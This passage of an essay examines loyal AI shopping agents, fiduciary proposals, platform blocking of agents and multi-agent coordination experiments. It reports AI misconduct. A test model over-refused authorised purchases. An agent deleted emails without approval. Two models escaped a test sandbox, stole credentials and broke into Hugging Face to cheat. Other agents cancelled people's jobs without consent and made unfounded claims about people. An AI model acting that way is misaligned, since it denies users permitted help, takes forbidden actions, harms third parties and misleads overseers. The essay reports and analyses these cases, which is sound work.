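They also doubt that courts will create the duty on their own. Under agency law, which governs people who act for others, the principal is expected to control the agent's actions directly, and users of an AI agent often don't. Kolt (2026) also applies agency law to AI agents and concludes that new legal and technical infrastructure is needed. The Stanford brief recommends that Congress pass a statute modeled on the 1974 law that governs US pension plans, which makes a company a fiduciary only for the functions it performs. The duty would apply only while an agent acts with a user's delegated authority, and would start in regulated sectors such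 as healthcare and finance, so it wouldn't cover our traveler at first. Lawsuits wouldn't help much either, because few people will discover a $40 loss and fewer will sue over it.

The brief's standard is the user's "best interests", whereas Reisman lets users decide what loyalty means. The two standards lead to the same result for secret commissions, but they could differ over Las Vegas, where a company with a legal duty to protect the user's interests would have a good reason to refuse.

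### Testing for loyalty

In *Loyal Agent Evals*, Greenwood (2026) tried to make loyalty measurable. The project, commissioned by Stanford's Loyal Agents Initiative, starts from a written contract that lists an agent's duties and a file that records what the user has authorized, such as spending limits and approved vendors. Greenwood put these duties and permissions into a model's instructions and gave the model 47 scenarios, 40 about consumers and seven about businesses. In one, a user wants a television for under $800, and the agent has an affiliate deal that pays 3% on some televisions.

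Seven automatic scorers check specific behavior, such as whether the agent offered a chance to confirm a purchase. A second AI model then compares the whole response with a description of what a loyal agent should do. In the April 2026 run, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini passed this comparison in 33 of the 40 consumer scenarios and all seven business ones. It offered a chance to confirm in all 47.

Only three scenarios tested commissions. The model passed all three, but a model that gave in to commissions half the time would still pass three independent tests one time in eight. GPT-4o mini is also a small model from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents.

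Most of the failures involved too much caution. The model refused requests that the user had clearly authorized, including a purchase, because it wrongly treated them as unauthorized. An agent that refuses to book a trip can't take a secret commission on it, but it also gives the traveler little help.

Greenwood's rule about commissions isn't quite settled either. One passage defines loyalty as making no recommendation influenced by a vendor's payment "without disclosure", which would allow the $340 booking if the agent disclosed the $30 payment. The scorer is stricter and allows no influence from the payment, disclosed or not. The stricter rule seems better to me, at least when the agent buys without asking the user.

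The test shows that a model can follow loyalty rules when its instructions spell them out, but it can't show whether a company that earns commissions would write those instructions.

### Two objections

Companies' terms of service are an obstacle to loyalty. Greenwood reviewed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found that none accepted duties of loyalty. Express denials of such duties appeared mainly in business contracts, but the consumer terms have much the same effect because they warn users not to rely on the output and cap the company's liability. Paying for a premium plan doesn't generally change this.

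Greenwood replies that companies can accept specific duties by contract, even if the supplier of the underlying model doesn't. Many companies that sell software to law firms already agree to act as the firm's confidential agent, because otherwise the firm's clients could lose the legal protection for what they tell their lawyers. So the arrangement is commercially possible. But law firms can insist on it because they couldn't safely use the software without it, and a person booking a flight has no such leverage. For ordinary consumers, I expect contracts to help mainly where a company wants to advertise its loyalty, so there is still a strong case for a statute.

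The other objection is that agents aren't reliable enough for this kind of trust. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents are not ready*, observe that people who delegate this much will naturally assume that the agent acts in their interest, keeps their information confidential and reports honestly. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe a February 2026 case in which a security researcher at Meta told an agent built on the open-source framework OpenClaw to recommend emails for deletion and wait for approval, but the agent deleted emails without waiting.

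Placing the duty on companies answers part of this. A company can owe its users loyalty even if its agent is imperfect, and if the agent is unreliable, the company can limit what it does or make it check with the user more often. But a ban on conflicts of interest wouldn't have saved the researcher's emails. Protecting them would require a duty of care, which covers competence, and the Stanford proposal concentrates on loyalty.

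### When the model misbehaves

Nobody appears to have profited from the deleted emails. A model can ignore its instructions or cheat on a task even when nobody earns a commission. Genasci Smith and colleagues also describe an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. To cheat on a test, two of its models escaped from the closed test environment, stole credentials and broke into the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI gains nothing from a break-in at another company, so a conflict of interest probably doesn't explain the incident.

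Business incentives and model behavior therefore need separate checks. A traveler could pay $20 a month for an agent that takes no commissions, and the agent could still report a booking it never made. Better training might fix that, but a perfectly obedient model would also obey a maker who told it to favor the $340 flight. Reisman's question is useful for exposing the maker's conflict of interest, but someone has to check with the airline to find out whether the agent made the booking.

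## Interoperability, negotiation and regulation

Even a perfectly loyal agent can't book a flight if the airline's website blocks it. In his July 2025 essay, Reisman therefore calls for a right to "interoperable personal AI tools", meaning tools that can exchange data and requests with systems from other makers. If a shop admits only its own agent, customers have to use an agent that also serves the shop's interests or shop without one. The shop could also admit outside agents but give its own agent better information, such as live stock levels. A loyal outside agent would then find worse deals through no fault of its maker.

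### One purchase, step by step

Reisman's slogan for a better arrangement is "Have your AI agent call my AI agent". He wrote in 2025 that protocols for negotiation between agents were emerging, and protocols now exist for some of the steps.

Suppose a parent asks an agent for a stroller that costs at most $400 and arrives by Friday. The agent first has to show the shop that it acts for the parent. OAuth, the standard behind many "connect your account" buttons, lets the parent give the agent limited access without sharing a password. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025, adds a digitally signed record of what the buyer authorized, so the shop can check that the $400 limit came from the parent.

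The agent then offers some data. The shop needs a postal code to quote for delivery, and perhaps the child's weight to suggest a model, but it doesn't need the parent's purchase history. The agent can send this information through Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which connects a model to outside tools and data, or Google's Agent2Agent protocol, which lets agents from different makers exchange messages. Neither protocol can make the shop use the data only for the stated purpose, so only a contract or privacy law might stop it from selling the postal code.

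The agents then bargain. The shop's agent offers $20 off if the shop may use the purchase for advertising, and the parent's agent replies that the shop may do so for 30 days. They can negotiate in ordinary English, but there seems to be no widely used standard for the terms, so they may interpret "advertising" differently. The IEEE, an engineering standards body, has worked on a partial solution called MyTerms, in which a person's software proposes a privacy agreement from a published list and the website accepts or declines it. That would cover common cases, but it would replace bargaining with a choice among fixed agreements.

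Finally, the shop's agent recommends a $430 stroller with better brakes. The parent's agent can tell the parent about it but can't buy it without asking. The signed limit lets the shop or the payment company refuse the order even if someone has tricked the agent into placing it. If the limit appeared only in the agent's instructions, it would work only if the agent obeyed them.

Reisman also wants "verifiably trustworthy" agents that help people decide which other agents to trust. This is the largest gap, because a signature can prove that an agent is authorized but not that it is loyal to its user. There is also no protocol that requires a shop to respond to an agent's request.

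### Four points of intervention

Reisman names four points of intervention: technology, regulation, markets, and users and their communities. He doesn't expect technology to be enough on its own. It should supply the protocols, and regulation should support open connections between AI systems. He expects those connections to limit corporate power, which would leave less for regulators to do directly.

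Reisman wants markets kept open so that companies can find ways to make money from services loyal to their users. If the United States fails to "billionaire proof" its AI, he wants other countries to build the tools and spread them abroad, and he mentions European efforts at digital sovereignty as a possible start. He says users and their communities should learn "digital civics" and demand tools that serve them. He concedes that users are "often lazy and careless", and again counts on simple tools from familiar brands.

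These four depend on each other. Users can't show much demand for an agent that shops block, and without visible demand, legislators have little reason to make shops open up. Infomediaries had the same problem. A law could break this cycle, but the ACCESS Act has stalled four times. For countries where democracy is backsliding, Reisman suggests that developers elsewhere could build tools and apply them as "hacks to wedge services back open".

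Reisman's answer to the political difficulty is a broad coalition. After the US midterm elections of November 2026, he argued that voters had given a mandate to change course on AI, but that the people working on remedies were scattered and short of money. He had already proposed a "loosely federated, 'big-tent' alliance", and he sees the start of one in the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which more than 60 organizations launched a few weeks before the vote. He hopes the coalition will address social media as well as AI. Project Liberty, one of its founders, had surveyed the problems that social media and AI share in an April report with the Social Web Foundation.

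He wants the alliance to be broad because there are many possible fixes, each with difficult details, and because institutions change only at human speed. That is a good reason to have many groups working at once, but it's less clear that a broad alliance can agree on the details. Organizations can all want "pro-human" AI and still disagree about whether Amazon must let an agent made by Meta use its store. Legislators also can't learn much about interoperability from a vote for tougher rules on AI and data centers.

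### Blocked agents

Amazon took the question of access to court in November 2025, when it sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over Comet, a browser whose assistant can log in to a customer's account and shop there. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and keep to public pages. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State, Federal Law* (2026), Amazon alleged that Comet broke both rules, which left Amazon unable to distinguish it from a human customer.

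On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems, finding "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken the federal anti-hacking law and its California equivalent. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) adds that Perplexity had continued after Amazon told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended the order during the appeal and threw it out on August 4.

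The appeals court's reasoning is close to Reisman's idea of delegation. According to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the judges held that the user, rather than Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. The assistant was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary people criminals for using agents. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject that reading (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*). On September 10, the court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

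But the ruling gives users much less than a right of access. The judges limited it to the anti-hacking laws and the facts before them, and said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. In comments published with McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue the users themselves. If an agent's visit counts as its user's, the user may also be the one who broke the terms.

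Amazon soon relied on those terms. On September 20, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from Muse, Amazon began blocking the agent. Customers saw a message saying that access by an unauthorized agent violated conditions they had agreed to. The next day, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Both moves use contract law instead of hacking law, Constantin (2026) notes in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). In May, Chesney had set the Perplexity trial for September 27, 2027, Miller (2026) reported in *Amazon-Perplexity AI dispute over AI shopping agents gets trial date*.

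eBay's user agreement bans "buy-for-me agents" and AI bots that place orders without human review. That rule still let Muse browse. Then, in November 2026, Muse stopped being able to retrieve listings for a user who had relied on it for several weeks to compile a daily digest of watches. Apetrei (2026), in *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta’s Muse*, reports that access was inconsistent by November 12, and that Muse sometimes sent people to outside sites that copied eBay's listings. eBay would say only that it is selective about third parties.

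The watch digest was a filter that a user had chosen for a platform's listings, and it made no purchases. Reisman called this kind of filter middleware before anyone sold AI agents. A ban on unsupervised purchases protects sellers from mistaken orders, but a block on the digest seems to protect only eBay's control over what its visitors see. The block may even make fraud easier, because it sends buyers to copies of the site.

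Other marketplaces are writing their own rules. Morton's *Depop Adds AI Agent Restrictions, Arbitration & Class Action Waiver* (2026) reports that Depop, which sells secondhand clothes, will restrict agents starting January 1, 2027. On December 2, Gazetteer SF's *the internet is starting to look like ‘complete anarchy’* (2026) described online businesses improvising policies while some users found ways around them.

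In Europe, the dispute is about competition law. Meta barred rival general-purpose chatbots from WhatsApp's tools for businesses while keeping its own assistant in the app. The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation in December 2025, and in February 2026 it told Meta that it intended to order temporary access for rivals while the case continued. The Commission is asking almost exactly Reisman's question, whether a platform may reserve its users for its own assistant. But this kind of competition case works only against a company that dominates its market, so it wouldn't make a medium-sized shop admit outside assistants.

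### Security, privacy and cost

Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which need a restaurant's consent before they take orders for it. The comparison suits an agent whose maker runs its own shopping business. An agent that only carries out one person's instructions is more like a friend who goes to the restaurant with that person's money, although an agent can make thousands of visits an hour and a friend can't.

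Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reports that Amazon cited concerns about security, privacy and transparency. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said in its launch announcement that Muse uses passwords and payment methods from secure storage, so it can't see them. Both statements could be true, since a system can store a password that its AI model never reads, though the stored passwords would still attract thieves.

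Agents also cost Amazon money. Advertisers pay for human attention, so Amazon says it has to filter out AI traffic before it bills them, according to eMarketer's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*. Perplexity replies that Amazon wants to suppress a rival product that undermines its advertising and upselling. Another of Amazon's complaints, that agents bypass its personalized shopping pages, gives Perplexity's claim some support, because a customer may send an agent precisely to avoid those pages.

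If every agent identified itself and had secure, limited permission from its user, Amazon could easily filter agent traffic and trace misuse to someone, and it wouldn't need to worry about stolen passwords. Amazon would still lose advertising and influence over shoppers, but that isn't a good reason to override the customer's choice. At present, though, Amazon's terms confine agents that identify themselves to the public pages, so they lose access that disguised agents may keep. A law requiring agents to identify themselves would be much fairer if it also required sites to admit them.

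Someone would still have to pay for access. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon's fight with Meta*, asks how payment will work and whether shoppers even want agents. If shops end up paying the agents' makers for each sale under these access deals, the makers would have a reason to be disloyal to users.

Reisman's fullest answer on privacy concerns social media. The Stanford legal scholar Daphne Keller had pointed out that a good filter needs to know who is connected to whom and how people react to posts, including people who never signed up for the filter. In reply, Reisman proposed two layers of intermediaries in *How Third-Party Social Media Middleware Can Protect Contextual Privacy* (2023). A few accredited custodians, acting as fiduciaries, would hold the sensitive data. Many small filtering services would send their algorithms to a custodian and get rankings back without seeing the data.

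This could work for part of the stroller purchase. A custodian could hold the parent's shopping history and card number, let a small agent use the history to rank strollers, and make the payment itself. Outside audits of the custodian would give Amazon better assurance than Meta's word about passwords. The agent can rank strollers without the data leaving the custodian, but completing the purchase means sending an address to a stranger. A manipulated agent could also ask the custodian to pay for the wrong stroller. Meta would probably apply to be a custodian, and with only a few custodians, each would have a lot of power over which agents could operate.

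### Separate agents, shared resources

Reisman's larger hope is that agents serving different people can negotiate results that suit everyone. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested something close to this, using up to five AI models and 77 scenarios in which people's requests competed for something scarce. They compared a single agent handling everyone's requests with teams in which each person had a separate agent and the agents could message each other.

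In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight budget of AI usage that was too small for all their jobs. In another, four programmers each wanted a fix included in a software release before a deadline. In a fully booked clinic, an agent could fit in an urgent patient only by moving a routine patient's appointment, and a run succeeded only if both patients ended up with a booking. The table gives results for two Claude models. The clinic row shows how often the agents succeeded, and the other rows show the value achieved as a share of the best possible.

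| Setting | Opus 5, separate agents | Opus 5, single agent | Sonnet 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Software release | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

In the fourth setting, which covered group food orders and bookings, one person made a specific request, such as having only a side dish. The single agent honored this request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

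Much of the trouble came from inactivity and late messages rather than hard bargaining. As the groups of researchers grew from 4 to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the group orders, someone had nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but the request reached that agent before it checked out in only 47–67% of cases.

In the research setting, the GPT and Qwen agents canceled or cut back other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher, so a high total score can hide one person's loss. In more than half of the group-order runs, the Claude agents made unfounded claims about people.

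These results are evidence against the idea that good outcomes will emerge once everyone has an agent and the agents can talk to each other. They are weaker evidence for leaving the job to a platform, because the single agent in these tests earned no commissions and had no reason to favor anyone, whereas a platform's agent often would have such a reason.

More talking doesn't always help, either. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents that couldn't message each other did better than those that could, 81.0% against 69.5%, although they still shared patient notes. An experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) suggests another problem, that similar agents tend to make the same choice. Groups of nine agents chose between services with limited capacity. In two of the models, the groups did markedly better when each agent received a different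 random number than when all nine received the same one, though the agents picked each service about equally often overall. If a million travelers use agents built on one model, many of those agents may try to book the same seat.

### Community norms

Simple rules fixed many of these failures. Paliskara and colleagues told the clinic agents to book urgent patients the same day instead of offering them a waitlist or other advice, to act on information from relatives, and to book before ending the call. Success rose to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5, well above the single agent's rate. In the software release, both models reached 97% when the agents knew the release manager's priorities and a lead agent announced which fix to drop.

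This fits an argument by Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, that AI agents need to be able to work out and follow the norms of the community they act in, because nobody can write down in advance everything an agent should do. With the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Hadfield has compared this to an employment contract. A worker told to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase, even though the contract doesn't mention vases. According to Reisman, Hadfield also noted at the 2025 Knight Institute symposium the need to support social processes that work both top-down and bottom-up.

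The clinic agents fell short of what Hadfield wants because they needed someone to spell out a rule that a new receptionist would probably pick up in a week. Social mediation, Reisman's second pillar, could supply such rules and reconcile them with loyalty. In the software release, one programmer's fix has to wait. The programmer's agent can accept this and still be loyal if the programmer agreed to the release manager's authority by joining the team.

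That works for a clinic or a team of programmers. It works less well for strangers who want the same airline seats, because they belong to no common group and the airline sets the rules. Written rules also weren't always enough. In the group orders, rules against overriding others and checking out early helped the Claude agents, but the single agent still did much better. Blocking checkout until an agent had read its messages fixed 73% of Opus 5's failed runs, compared with 46% for simply trying again. Whoever runs the shared cart has to build that block, and this will often be the platform. Reisman's right of access would let a loyal agent use the platform, but it leaves open who writes the rules there.

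His third pillar, reputation, might help with the false claims. If an agent invented facts about other people, other agents could learn to distrust it, and perhaps its maker too. To do that, they would have to recognize the agent when it reappeared, so Reisman has his own reason to want agents to identify themselves, as Amazon's terms already require.
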